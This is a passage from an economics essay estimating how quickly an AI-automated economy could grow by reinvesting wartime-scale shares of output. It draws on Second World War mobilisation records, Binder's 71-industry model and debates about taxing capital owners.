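A depreciation rate of 20 per cent is roughly equivalent to writing off equipment evenly over five years, which is close to what technology companies assume for their servers. Fortune (2026) reports that these companies write off AI chips over five or six years, whereas steel mills and rail tracks lasted 40 to 45 years. The article also cites an argument that the chips' real economic lives are much shorter than the write-off period.

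The companies disagree about how long to assume their servers will last. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft assumed three or four years in 2017 and six by 2024, according to theCUBE Research. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* records that Amazon went back to five years for some of its servers and network equipment in January 2025, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year. Amazon had also retired some equipment early, which cost about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. In a filing quoted by the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, it blamed the faster development of technology, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs. These are accounting choices, and a longer assumed life raises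 reported profit, so they are weak evidence of how long the chips will last.

The disagreement is partly about how to define a useful life. In the Fortune article, an asset is obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its running costs and the cost of the money tied up in it. That is the right test for deciding whether to buy a chip, but a company that already owns one has a reason to keep using it as long as its revenue exceeds its running costs. SiliconANGLE (2025) argues that AI chips stay useful for much longer than critics claim, and points out that Amazon found it could keep earlier servers in use beyond three years because it had many uses for them. Scarce electricity would favor replacing chips sooner, since an owner with a fixed power supply may do better by giving it to a newer chip.

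Obsolescence also differs from wear. Suppose a company replaces a chip after three years with one that costs the same and does twice the work. In money terms the company has only maintained its capital, but it has doubled its computing capacity. A forecast of physical output that uses a depreciation rate based on falling prices therefore makes AI investment look more wasteful than it is. When a chip burns out, however, part of the spending on its replacement only restores lost capacity.

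Replacement will soon be a large expense for the companies building data centres today. CTech cites a projection that yearly depreciation at four big technology companies could exceed $430 billion within five years, which is nearly three-fifths of their planned capital spending for 2026.

A whole automated economy would probably be less exposed. Binder finds that the robots and chips needed to replace workers make up only a small fraction of its output, and that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the growth rate. If chips were a tenth of the capital stock and lasted three years, while everything else wore out at 5 per cent a year, average depreciation would be about 8 per cent a year. With a capital-output ratio of 3, replacing worn-out capital would take 23 or 24 per cent of output instead of 15, and reinvesting 55 per cent of output would give growth of 10.5 per cent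 a year.

### When the output is weapons

The contrast between war and investment disappears if an automated economy uses its output to make arms. Military planners funded early work on the input-output tables that Binder uses because they wanted to know how quickly industry could switch to making weapons. He expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in weapons from artillery shells to drones, while needing no workers to make them and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them.

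A stockpile of drones adds as little to the next year's output as a stockpile of shells did in 1944. If the country in the worked example put half of its extra 40 per cent into weapons and half into machines, its output would reach about 131 after four years instead of 170. If it put the whole 40 per cent into weapons, it could repeat the wartime shares almost exactly while its output stayed at 100.

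But a government that expects a conflict later has a reason to build factories first. Suppose one state spends 40 a year on arms from the start. Its rival builds machines for four years, then stops expanding and puts 40 per cent of its larger output into arms. At the growth rate in the example, the rival needs almost six more years to build as many weapons. If its output had doubled every 20 months, as in Binder's case of an economy that reinvests half its output, it would need less than one year. Its weapons would also be newer. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study of American war production, notes that by 1945 the American military had different weapons from the ones it had in 1940.

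If a state builds factories before weapons, a rival may attack before the weapons are ready. The United States could take that risk in 1940 because it was mostly safe from attack and, as Hacker points out, had years to mobilise before its costliest campaigns. Its planners had expected mobilisation to take 18 months, but it took several years. A state with a hostile neighbour might not dare to wait, and the closer the threat seemed, the more of its output it would put into weapons, which produce nothing. Rivalry could then lead a state to devote a wartime share of its output to the military without reinvesting a high share.

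## How long the high share would have to last

Wartime governments could tell their people that the burden would end with the war. In an automated economy, the length of the effort would depend on how soon reinvestment produced returns and how quickly industry could reorganise to make machines.

### How long the wartime shares lasted

None of the main powers kept its wartime share near the peak for more than about four years. The table shows how many years each country's share was within ten percentage points of its recorded peak, and how many years it was 40 per cent or more. The counts come from the yearly figures in Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998), which cover 1939 to 1944.

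| Country | Peak share | Years within ten points of the peak | Years at 40% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 55% | 4 (1941–44) | 5 (1940–44) |
| Soviet Union | 61% | 3 (1942–44) | 3 (1942–44) |
| Germany | 70% | 2 (1942–43) | 4 (1940–43) |
| United States | 45% | 2 (1943–44) | 2 (1943–44) |
| Japan | 76% | 1 (1944) | 2 (1943–44) |

Harrison thinks Germany's share probably reached three quarters in 1944, which would give it a fifth year above 40 per cent. The table also leaves out the last months of the war. Figures for shares of net product do include 1945, and they show a fall of about ten points that year in both the United States and Britain, so counting 1945 would lengthen either country's peak by at most a year.

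Measured by a count of workers, the high share in the United States lasted three years instead of two. The Independent Institute, a free-market research organisation, adds together soldiers, the military's civilian employees, workers in military supply industries and the unemployed. In fiscal 1940 these groups made up 17.6 per cent of the labour force, and nearly all of them were unemployed. From fiscal 1943 to fiscal 1945 they made up more than 40 per cent, and nearly all of them were doing war work. The share then fell abruptly to about 10 per cent.

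The shares had also risen quickly. The Soviet share rose by 44 points between 1940 and 1942, the largest two-year rise of any power. Britain's largest was 38 points and America's 31 or 32. But a share can rise because output falls, and Harrison estimates that Soviet output fell by about a third in those two years. Soviet military spending rose from 17 to about 40 per cent of 1940 output, a rise of about 23 points. The Soviet share then fell from 61 per cent in 1943 to 53 per cent in 1944 because output recovered by almost a fifth while military spending stayed about the same.

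Victory ended the American and British war efforts, so neither shows how much longer people could have sustained them. Harrison's lecture describes the German and Japanese economies as excessively mobilised before they collapsed in 1945. Bombing, invasion and blockade helped cause the collapse, so these economies are also poor tests of endurance.

A high share can reduce the supplies it depends on. Harrison explains that in poor countries at war, industry that had switched to weapons had less to sell to farmers in exchange for food, so less food reached the cities. An automated economy could face similar shortages if it built factories faster than the power stations and mines that supply them.

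### When a high saver overtakes a low saver

Suppose two automated countries start with the same output. One reinvests 20 per cent of its output every year and consumes 80 per cent. The other reinvests 60 per cent and consumes 40 per cent. The second country's output grows faster, so it will eventually consume more than the first.

The growth formula gives the date. Each country grows at its reinvestment share divided by the capital-output ratio, minus depreciation. If the ratio and the depreciation rate are the same in both, depreciation does not affect the difference between their growth rates, which is the gap in shares divided by the ratio. At that speed the high saver has to make up a twofold difference in consumption. In general:

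**crossover time = ln(low saver's consumption share ÷ high saver's consumption share) ÷ (gap in reinvestment shares ÷ capital-output ratio)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With these shares, ln(80 ÷ 40) is 0.69. Dividing the 40-point gap by a ratio of 3 gives 13.3 per cent a year, so the crossover comes after 5.2 years. At a ratio of 10, it comes after 17 years.

| High saver's reinvestment share, against 20% | Ratio 1 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
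|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (American wartime peak) | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 15 years |
| 60% | 1.7 years | 5.2 years | 17 years |
| 76% (Japanese wartime peak) | 2.1 years | 6.4 years | 21 years |

The wait before consumption moves ahead depends much more on the ratio than on the share. At a ratio of 3, the wait is 3.75 years for even a tiny increase above 20 per cent, and less than twice that for an increase all the way to Japan's 76 per cent. Any country that kept up a higher share at this ratio would therefore wait about as long as Britain stayed near its wartime peak, or longer. At a ratio near 1, which a doubling every year implies, the wait would be around two years, or about as long as the United States stayed near its peak.

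At a ratio of 10, overtaking the low saver might be of little benefit. If capital wears out at 5 per cent a year, replacement alone takes half of output. The country that reinvests 20 per cent shrinks by 3 per cent a year, while the one that reinvests 60 per cent grows by only 1 per cent. Their consumption becomes equal after 17 years, at about 48 each, well below the 80 that the low saver started with. An economy with such a high ratio would need much longer-lived capital. With depreciation of 2 per cent, the low saver's consumption would stay at 80 and the high saver's would reach 80 in 17 years.

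The crossover also comes well before the high saver has made up for the consumption it gave up. Its total consumption since the start catches up after a little over nine years at a ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5 per cent, and after 31 years at a ratio of 10 and depreciation of 2 per cent. In the second case, someone who was sixty at the start might not live long enough to come out ahead.

The high saver can lower its share from 60 per cent before the crossover. If it cuts the share to 20 per cent after four years, at a ratio of 3, its output is by then 182, and it can consume about 146 a year when the low saver consumes 86. It then needs less than two more years to make up all the consumption it gave up. This assumes that plants that made machines can switch to consumer goods immediately, which the experience of American war plants makes doubtful. If they can, a short period of very high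 reinvestment followed by a return to ordinary shares would make up the lost consumption sooner than a permanently high share.

A rival could make it risky for a country to stop reinvesting a high share of its output. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), two countries start with equal output and a maximum growth rate of 80 per cent a year. One reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second.

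### A small automated sector in an ordinary economy

These calculations start with fully automated countries. A country that starts with today's economy has to build its first automated factories with goods from ordinary factories. Binder expects the automated sector to start very small but grow quickly.

In his simplest model, the automated sector reinvests everything it produces and grows at the maximum growth rate, *g*. The rest of the economy has a constant output, *Y*, and sends the new sector a share *s* of that output each year. If *K* is the automated sector's capital, then:

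**yearly increase in K = g × K + s × Y**

The sector starts with nothing, so after *t* years its capital is (s × Y ÷ g) × (e^(g × t) − 1), where *e* is about 2.718. National output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If the capital-output ratio is *k*, that happens when K equals k × Y, which gives:

**time to first doubling = ln(1 + g × k ÷ s) ÷ g**

With a ratio of 3, the results are:

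| Share of the old economy's output diverted | Maximum growth 50% a year | Maximum growth 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.1 years | 12.0 years |
| 40% | 3.1 years | 5.6 years |

Binder's figures are about five years if the economy diverts 13 per cent of its output and about twelve years if it diverts 0.1 per cent. The formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years at a maximum growth rate of 60 per cent.

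When the automated sector can grow quickly, tripling the diverted share saves only two years, because most of the sector's capital comes from its own reinvestment. When the sector's maximum growth rate is low, outside investment supplies much more of the capital, and tripling the share cuts the time by more than half. So a wartime share would make the most difference in a slow-growing automated economy, where people would also wait the longest to benefit.

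In this model the national reinvestment share becomes very high while people in the old economy consume the same amount throughout. If the old economy keeps diverting 13 per cent of its output, and the maximum growth rate is 50 per cent, the diverted output and the new sector's own reinvestment together make up 24 per cent of national output after two years, 44 per cent after four, and 77 per cent after seven.

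The model is too optimistic in holding the old economy's output constant. The United States spends about 13 per cent of its output on structures, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on what it could divert. But some of that spending replaces worn-out capital. If the old economy diverted the full 13 per cent, and its capital wore out at 5 per cent a year, it would lose more than a fifth of its capital in five years.

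The ratio of 3 does not match either growth rate in the table. With 5 per cent depreciation, a sector that can grow by 50 per cent a year must have a ratio of about 1.8, which shortens its first doubling from 5.1 to 4.2 years. A sector that can grow by only 10 per cent a year must have a ratio of about 6.7, which lengthens its first doubling from 12 to 18 years.

The bottom row of the table also assumes that the country produces the right goods, which it may not. An economy can divert 40 per cent of its output to automated factories only if at least 40 per cent of what it produces is useful for building them.

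### The 71-sector model

Binder's larger model takes account of this by dividing the American economy into 71 industries. Each industry's own stock of capital limits how much it can produce. Its output first has to cover what other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital and what people consume. Only the rest can become new capital. At every moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and what kinds of capital to build.

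The planner tries to reach the mix of industries that grows fastest. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, this is the best strategy for almost any long-term goal. Even a planner who ultimately wanted as many shoes as possible would first build up the fastest-growing mix and switch to shoes near the end.

That mix is very different from today's economy, as these figures from *The AI Industrial Explosion* show:

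| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Together these six industries make up about 10 per cent of output now and would make up 62 per cent at maximum growth. The shares are only a rough guide because they use current prices, which would change a great deal before then. Robot manufacturing and data centres would together make up less than 2 per cent.

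Because industries grow at different speeds, the model has no single date at which the economy doubles. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size. Machinery and metals double within months, but power generation takes longer because it needs a lot of capital and is already a large industry.

| Operating hours | Utilities double | Reach 4 times | Reach 8 times |
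|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These figures include the cost of robots and chips. Free labour would save only a few months. The first doubling takes longest because the planner has to expand the industries that make capital goods before those industries can equip the rest of the economy.

The table assumes consumption stays as it is today. With plants running around the clock, the reinvestment share then passes 60 per cent by the second year and approaches 90 per cent by the fourth. Binder thinks no real economy would hold consumption down for that long, so he also lets it grow at a steady rate after a one-year delay. The delay is necessary because several industries now devote everything they have left over to consumption, so they cannot supply more of it and expand at the same time. The reinvestment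 share then stays at around 40 or 50 per cent in the early years, depending on how fast consumption grows. With the faster consumption growth, utilities take 3.2 years to double instead of 2.4.

He then caps the planner's reinvestment share and adds construction lags. A lag is the time between spending on a factory and getting any output from it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. The average lag is about half the construction time, because builders install some of the materials and equipment just before the factory opens. The table shows how long utilities take to double and then quadruple their present output, with plants running around the clock.

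| Maximum reinvestment share | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% | 2.4 / 3.9 years | 4.1 / 6.0 years | 5.7 / 7.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 years | 4.3 / 6.6 years | 5.8 / 8.4 years |
| 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 years | 5.3 / 8.5 years | 6.7 / more than 10 years |

Even with reinvestment capped at 20 per cent, about the current US share, the first doubling takes under six years if there is no lag. For that doubling, a half-year lag matters more than the difference between reinvesting 30 and 70 per cent. The share matters more after that. With no lag, the second doubling takes 1.5 years at 70 per cent and 2.8 years at 30 per cent.

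With a half-year lag and half of output reinvested, it takes 4.3 years to double utilities and 6.6 to quadruple them. That is somewhat longer than Britain stayed near its wartime peak. But in this model people never consume less than they do today, so they would only be waiting for an improvement.

### Why saving more stops helping

Reinvestment shares above about 70 per cent do not make Binder's transition noticeably faster. Most of today's output consists of things like meals, haircuts, medical care and clothing, and the industries that supply them do not make machine tools. If people gave up restaurant meals tomorrow, the country would still have to wait for its existing machine-tool makers to build more machine-tool factories.

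The exact figure of 70 per cent comes partly from the model's assumption that consumption cannot fall below today's level, which means the share can rise only as output grows. The share passes 60 per cent by the second year, so a limit of 70 per cent has little time to affect a doubling that takes 2.4 years. The finding also applies only to the transition. Once the economy has reached its fastest-growing mix, every additional point of reinvestment makes it grow faster.

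Binder tests two ways to free up more resources. In one, people postpone buying durable goods such as cars and refrigerators, whose production the American government stopped during the war. He puts these goods at less than 2 per cent of consumption and finds that postponing them makes a negligible difference. In the other, the planner dismantles some of the country's roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment and reuses part of their value. This saves a few months at most, even with an unrealistically high rate of recovery. Much of the capital is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and most of the rest produces things people still consume.

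In both tests, people keep everything else they have now, so neither resembles a general wartime cut in consumption. Cutting services would free some electricity, building crews and materials for other industries. In the 1940s it would also have freed workers, who were scarce. An automated economy can build robots to do the work, so it would gain less from releasing people, except perhaps at the beginning. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the early boom, before robots are plentiful.

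### Converting factories in wartime

The war is weaker evidence than it seems that consumer industries can change what they make very quickly, because armies use much of what civilians use. A mill that makes shirts can make uniforms, and a cannery can feed soldiers instead of households. This output counts towards the wartime share as soon as the military buys it, but it could never count towards the reinvestment share. Much of Germany's share also went on military pay, which needed no new kind of factory.

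Munitions output was harder to expand, even though the United States had, according to Hacker, the world's largest reserve of commercial industrial capacity that it could convert to war production. It still had to build new munitions plants and expand its output of steel, aluminium, rubber and energy. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of American war production, says munitions output rose from almost nothing in 1939 to a peak in late 1943 and early 1944. That took about four years, roughly as long as electricity output takes to double in Binder's model with a half-year lag.

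In some ways, wartime conversion was easier than the expansion an automated economy would need. Car factories already had presses, machine tools and people who knew how to build engines, which they could use to make tanks and aircraft. An automated economy most needs the plants that make the presses and machine tools. Motor vehicles are 1.8 per cent of American output today and machinery is 1.1 per cent, so converting every car plant to machinery, even if that were possible, would still leave machinery far below 17 per cent. Vehicle output would also have to more than triple as a share of the economy.

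In other ways, expansion would be easier for an automated economy. The United States had to rebuild an arms industry that had almost disappeared in peacetime and train millions of people to work in it. Copies of an AI system would not need separate training. Wartime manufacturers also learned to adapt their products to their factories. Hacker notes that they simplified many weapons to make more of them, and designers of robots and machine tools could do the same. Binder's calculation does not account for such redesign.

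War planners also had much less time to get the balance right. They needed weapons soon, so a large new steelworks that would take five years to prove worthwhile could be a mistake. An automated economy that expected to grow for a decade would have good reason to build the steelworks first. Being able to keep expanding whatever was about to run short should help it sustain a high share for longer than a war economy could.

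### What the model assumes

The planner knows what every industry will need and never builds the wrong factory, but wartime governments often did. Harrison quotes American army officers who warned in March 1942 that some new plants would stand idle for lack of materials, while others used scarce materials to make guns without sights. He says that only some countries could absorb such errors. In a boom without a planner, investors would probably make comparable mistakes, such as building robot factories before there was enough electricity to run them.

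The planner also guarantees that everyone can go on consuming as much as today, which a market would not do. Binder expects competition for machinery and builders to raise the prices of physical goods at first. Some people might then have to consume less for several years, even if the economy as a whole could have maintained their living standards.

The model starts with full automation. Forethought expects physical tasks to be automated later than cognitive ones, partly because data on how people do physical work is expensive to collect. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, far longer than it estimates doubling would take once robots build more robots. Early in a real transition, growth in the number of robots could be much closer to the slower rate. Binder accepts that a gradual start would add time, but he points out that industry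 would probably have begun to shift towards automation and capital goods before AI could do everything, which would save time. He does not estimate which effect is larger.

Finally, the model uses production methods from 2017. Binder considers this conservative, because factories designed for robots should be more productive than factories designed for people. But American industry in 2017 ran largely on fossil fuels, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. If the economy ran on solar power and batteries, at costs projected for 2030, its maximum growth rate would fall from 79 to 45 per cent a year. With 5 per cent depreciation, a country that reinvested 60 per cent of its output would then need about three and a half years to overtake one that reinvested 20 per cent, instead of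 about two.

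## Threat, consent and coercion

Wartime governments could take half of a country's output because they had most people's consent and could compel the rest. People agreed because they could see the enemy, expected the war to end and believed that others were doing their share. The governments' means of compulsion were conscription, taxes, rationing, and wage and price controls.

Consent and coercion are hard to separate, since people obey a rule more readily when they think it is fair. But the United States had a dangerous rival before it had a consensus, and it still had controls after the consensus ended, so its history gives some idea of what each could achieve without the other.

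### Before Pearl Harbor and after victory

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Americans knew that war was possible but were reluctant to pay for preparations. Most of their rubber came from the Far East, yet neither the tyre companies nor the government would fund an adequate stockpile. Rockoff points out that rubber was still plentiful, and that most Americans did not want to join the war that would make it scarce. Car companies resisted pressure to make some weapons alongside their cars, arguing that converting everything at once, when they had to, would be more efficient. In late 1940 Walter Reuther, a rising official of the car workers' union, proposed that the whole industry pool its plants to build military aircraft. Rockoff says that nothing on this scale was possible until Pearl Harbor, and that people largely forgot the plan afterwards.

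After the attack on Pearl Harbor, objections that would normally have delayed a project lost their force. On 23 December 1941 the Justice Department sued a group of oil and pipeline companies, which faced a possible penalty of $1.5 billion. The companies said they could not build wartime pipelines under that threat, so the department soon settled for very little. In Tennessee, residents of Oak Ridge objected to losing their land to the Manhattan Project. Congress investigated briefly, and the project went ahead. In both cases, majority consent made it easier for the government to override a minority.

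The government also took care to make the sacrifice look shared. Americans searched their homes for old tyres and rubber mats, although manufacturers could not turn much of this rubber into new tyres, and Rockoff thinks the campaign mainly helped morale. Soap makers paid for another campaign to get households to save cooking fat for explosives, because they feared soap rationing would teach their customers to use less. Economists often suggest letting people sell spare ration coupons, but as far as Rockoff knows the government never tried it. He suspects officials thought it would spoil the message that everyone had to go without. Civilians actually gave up very little food. They had less sugar and coffee than before the war, but more meat.

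Even so, people broke the rules when they stood to gain. Illegal slaughterhouses supplied restaurants at prices far above the official ones, and shoppers without coupons could buy meat on the black market. Landlords whose rents were fixed put off repairs, and confectioners sold smaller bars made from cheaper ingredients. Despite the unions' promise not to strike, some workers walked out without their union's approval, and the government seized a number of firms in response. Rockoff does not estimate how much trade escaped the controls, but he considers the controls fairly successful while national unity lasted.

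The price controls failed soon after victory. Ranchers expected the limits on meat prices to end, so they kept their animals off the market. The resulting shortages angered the public, and some people proposed nationalising the ranches. Officials ended strikes by allowing higher wages and prices in the industries concerned, which undermined the idea that everyone was making the same sacrifice. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had helped run the controls, later wrote that permanent controls did not "commend themselves to anyone who ever undertook to administer them".

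In the United States, compulsion worked for about four years while it had broad consent, and broke down quickly once that consent faded. Germany and the Soviet Union relied much more on force, so the American experience is a poor guide to how long a dictatorship could have kept its controls.

### Conscription and taxes on the rich

Belief in a shared burden may have mattered a great deal in the history of taxation. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage describe data on top tax rates in twenty countries over two centuries, and find that heavy taxes on the rich came with mass armies. Before 1914, no country taxed high incomes at more than 10 per cent, Kenneth Scheve says in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* (2016). Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War adopted top rates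 above 70 per cent, and some went above 90 per cent in the Second World War.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that heavy wartime taxes on the rich partly made up for an unfairness, because governments conscripted workers but not capital, and owners of capital profited from wartime demand. They call this a *compensatory argument*, meaning an argument for taxing the rich to correct an advantage that the state has given them. Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of labour. David Lloyd George, then in charge of Britain's finances, made a milder version of the argument in 1914. He said that with millions of men volunteering to risk their lives, those who could not volunteer would not begrudge a fair share of their possessions (quoted in Scheve and Stasavage 2015, *Taxing the Rich*).

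Scheve says the countries most desperate for money did not tax the rich most, as they should have if governments had simply needed the money. He adds that democracies raised taxes on the rich in response to mass mobilisation much more than other states did. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) finds very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised inheritance taxes and little evidence that wider voting rights did. A study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), finds that top income tax rates rose substantially in wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served.

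Fairness is a less certain explanation for the link. The Cato Institute's review, *Taxing the Rich*, accepts that mobilisation and top tax rates rose together, but objects that Scheve and Stasavage offer only two pieces of evidence for their explanation. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) instead describes a conflict between classes. In their data on up to 18 countries, mass war led to heavier taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent them. If they are right, a government might find it very hard to tax the owners of an automated economy, even in an emergency, because those owners would have far greater resources than any earlier elite.

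Either way, once the wars ended, supporters of high taxes could no longer appeal to wartime sacrifice, and the high rates eventually came down.

### Reinvesting profits

An automated economy might not need this kind of bargain, because nobody would have to give up wages. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that wages have long made up around 60 per cent of income. A government that wants half of output therefore has to take much of it from workers, by taxing them, borrowing from them or limiting what they can buy. If most income were profit, its owners could reinvest half of output without asking anyone else.

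*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Patel and the economist Philip Trammell, explains why owners might reinvest. Today labour is a bottleneck, so when rich people accumulate capital, they reduce the return on it and push up wages. Once machines can replace workers, extra machines keep their value, and owners' share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

From then on, whoever saves the most gradually comes to own the most. Trammell cites research showing that the rich have tended to save more than the poor, but his argument depends only on some people saving more than others for a long time. The average reinvestment share then rises even if nobody changes their habits, as with the two countries that reinvest 20 and 60 per cent of their output.

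Ownership is also already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 per cent owned no shares. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell's estimate, well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. He suggests that after full automation the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate. The highest national income coefficient on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. A few people could therefore decide how much of the world's output to reinvest.

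Firms can also reinvest profits before shareholders receive them. Google, Meta and Amazon spent more cash than they earned in the third quarter of 2026, and no government forced them to. But this was one quarter in an investment boom, and three companies that expect to win a new market are not typical of other businesses.

Trammell's argument is a better guide to who will own the capital than to how much they will reinvest. Suppose the heaviest savers reinvest 25 per cent of their income and everyone else reinvests 10. The heaviest savers would eventually own nearly everything, but the reinvestment share would never rise above 25 per cent. With a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5 per cent, the economy would then grow by only 3.3 per cent a year. It would reach a wartime share only if some owners reinvested half or more of their income and kept doing so after becoming extremely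 rich. The rich save more than the poor today, but that does not show that anyone would keep reinvesting that much. Trammell also mentions heirs who squander their fortunes, and rich people who might give away far more than they ever have.

### How much income would be profit

The reply also assumes that most income would be profit. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) supports this with a model in which computers can do all the work that growth depends on. People could still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Average wages would be higher than before automation but would stop rising with output.

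Labour's share of income would then shrink quickly. If output rose from 100 to 800 while total wages stayed at 60, wages would fall from 60 per cent to 7.5 per cent of income. At Binder's rate of growth with half of output reinvested, this would take five years. Other economists expect workers to do worse. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* quotes a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who find that wages collapse under full automation if there is a limit to the complexity of tasks humans can do.

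Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks wages could instead remain a large part of income. In his interview with Patel, he describes an experiment in which people paid much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by an AI. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human's print fell sharply, while the price of the AI's print did not change. Imas concludes that people value the connection with a particular artist. They might also pay for a human doctor to explain a diagnosis, even if machines did the rest of the doctor's job.

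If people spent most of their money on services performed by humans, wages would remain high and owners alone could not reinvest a very high share of output. Trammell agrees that this is possible, but he expects machines to provide so many new things to buy that spending on these services stays small, as spending on singers did while people grew richer over the centuries. Imas replies that economists lack the data to tell. The evidence from one art print is not enough to settle the question.

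### People who live on transfers

If Trammell and Restrepo are right, most people would depend on whatever capital they owned and on transfers, meaning money or services the government funds through taxes. In a democracy, capital owners would need these people's votes even though they would not need their labour.

Imas admits that the models he and Trammell use leave out politics. He cites the political scientist Andy Hall, who observes that a 2 per cent rise in unemployment completely changes the political climate. A sudden loss of jobs might therefore bring a quick response, as the pandemic did, but a slow loss might not. American telephone companies, for example, automated their switchboards gradually between 1920 and 1940, and many operators ended up in worse-paid work. Patel adds that it would be politically awkward to pay a dismissed programmer $200,000 a year when many people with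 jobs earn much less. Trammell thinks there would be only a narrow window in which AI replaced many workers without making the economy much larger.

How much the transfers slow growth depends on their size. Suppose that owners receive all income and reinvest 60 per cent of what they keep after tax, while the government gives the tax revenue to people who consume all of it. The ratio is again 3, and depreciation is 5 per cent.

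| Tax on all income | Reinvestment share | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 15% |
| 20% | 48% | 11% |
| 43% | 34% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 24% | 3% |

Scheve and Stasavage report that by the end of the twentieth century the governments in their study collected an average of 43 per cent of output. In this example, a tax at that rate would lengthen the doubling time from about five years to about eleven. Real governments also invest some of their revenue, which would reduce the loss of growth.

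The conflict would ease if people wanted a particular standard of living rather than a share of output. If transfers stay at 40 while output grows from 100 to 400, the tax needed to pay for them falls from 40 per cent to 10, and the reinvestment share rises from 36 to 54 per cent. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. People who expected this within ten years might agree to wait. But if they compared themselves with the owners, they might want their transfers to grow as fast as profits, in which case the tax would never fall.

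A tax on what owners consume would reduce reinvestment less than a tax on what they earn. In the example without any tax, owners reinvest 60 and consume 40. If they halved their consumption, the government could pay out 20 and reinvestment would stay at 60. But owners might cut their reinvestment instead, and the tax can never raise more than the 40 they consume. Trammell argues for a steeply progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, and says it would have to be global. Such a tax would fall most heavily on the people who reinvest most, so preventing extreme inequality could slow growth.

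Owners have some reason from history to think that voters would not impose such a tax. Scheve and Stasavage find that neither giving poorer people the vote nor high inequality was enough to make democracies tax the rich heavily. They doubt that money in politics is the main reason taxes stayed lower. Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden did so in 2004, although private money matters less in their elections than in American ones. In surveys of Americans that Scheve described to Stanford News, only a minority supported a much more progressive tax system.

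This evidence comes from countries where most voters lived on wages, and it may not apply to people who live on transfers. Voters in those countries also accepted large general taxes in peacetime, even as the top rates fell. After full automation, a general tax would take nearly all its revenue from owners of capital, even if it taxed every dollar at the same rate, because almost nobody else would have much income.

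The compensatory argument could also return. If a government subsidised robot factories and overruled local objections to them while telling everyone else to wait for higher living standards, it would be favouring the owners of capital. Scheve and Stasavage find that people support taxing the rich most strongly when the state's own decisions have given the rich an advantage. Citizens would therefore have a better case for taxing the profits the more the state did to raise reinvestment.

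The government of a fully automated economy might still ignore its citizens. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. He compares a fully automated state to a country whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore the population. The computer scientist David Duvenaud similarly argues, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, that people who contributed nothing to the economy could only campaign for a larger share of what the machines produced. In such a state, high reinvestment would need little consent, but the government might have to use force to protect the machines' owners from everyone else.

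### Rivalry between states

A race between countries could supply a motive to reinvest that profit does not. Carl Shulman warned in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a country which holds back could face rivals whose economies grow to 10, then 100, then 1,000 times the size of its own. Binder adds that a small country with automated industry could have far more firepower than a much more populous country without it.

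The American record before Pearl Harbor suggests that a rival alone may not be enough to create a consensus. Germany and Japan were already at war, yet the United States devoted only 11 per cent of its output to the military in 1941, and the consensus came only when Japan attacked. An economic rival might never attack. It would just report higher growth every year, and a government would have to persuade people that this put them in danger. But a rival that doubled its output every year or two would be much harder to ignore than one that grew slightly faster.

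A race would also differ from the world wars because automated states would have little use for mass armies. Scheve expects future wars to involve drones and professional soldiers, so he does not expect the high tax rates to return. Lower taxes would leave owners with more profit to reinvest. But a government that asked people to consume less for national security could no longer point to a matching sacrifice by the rich.

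### Whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage

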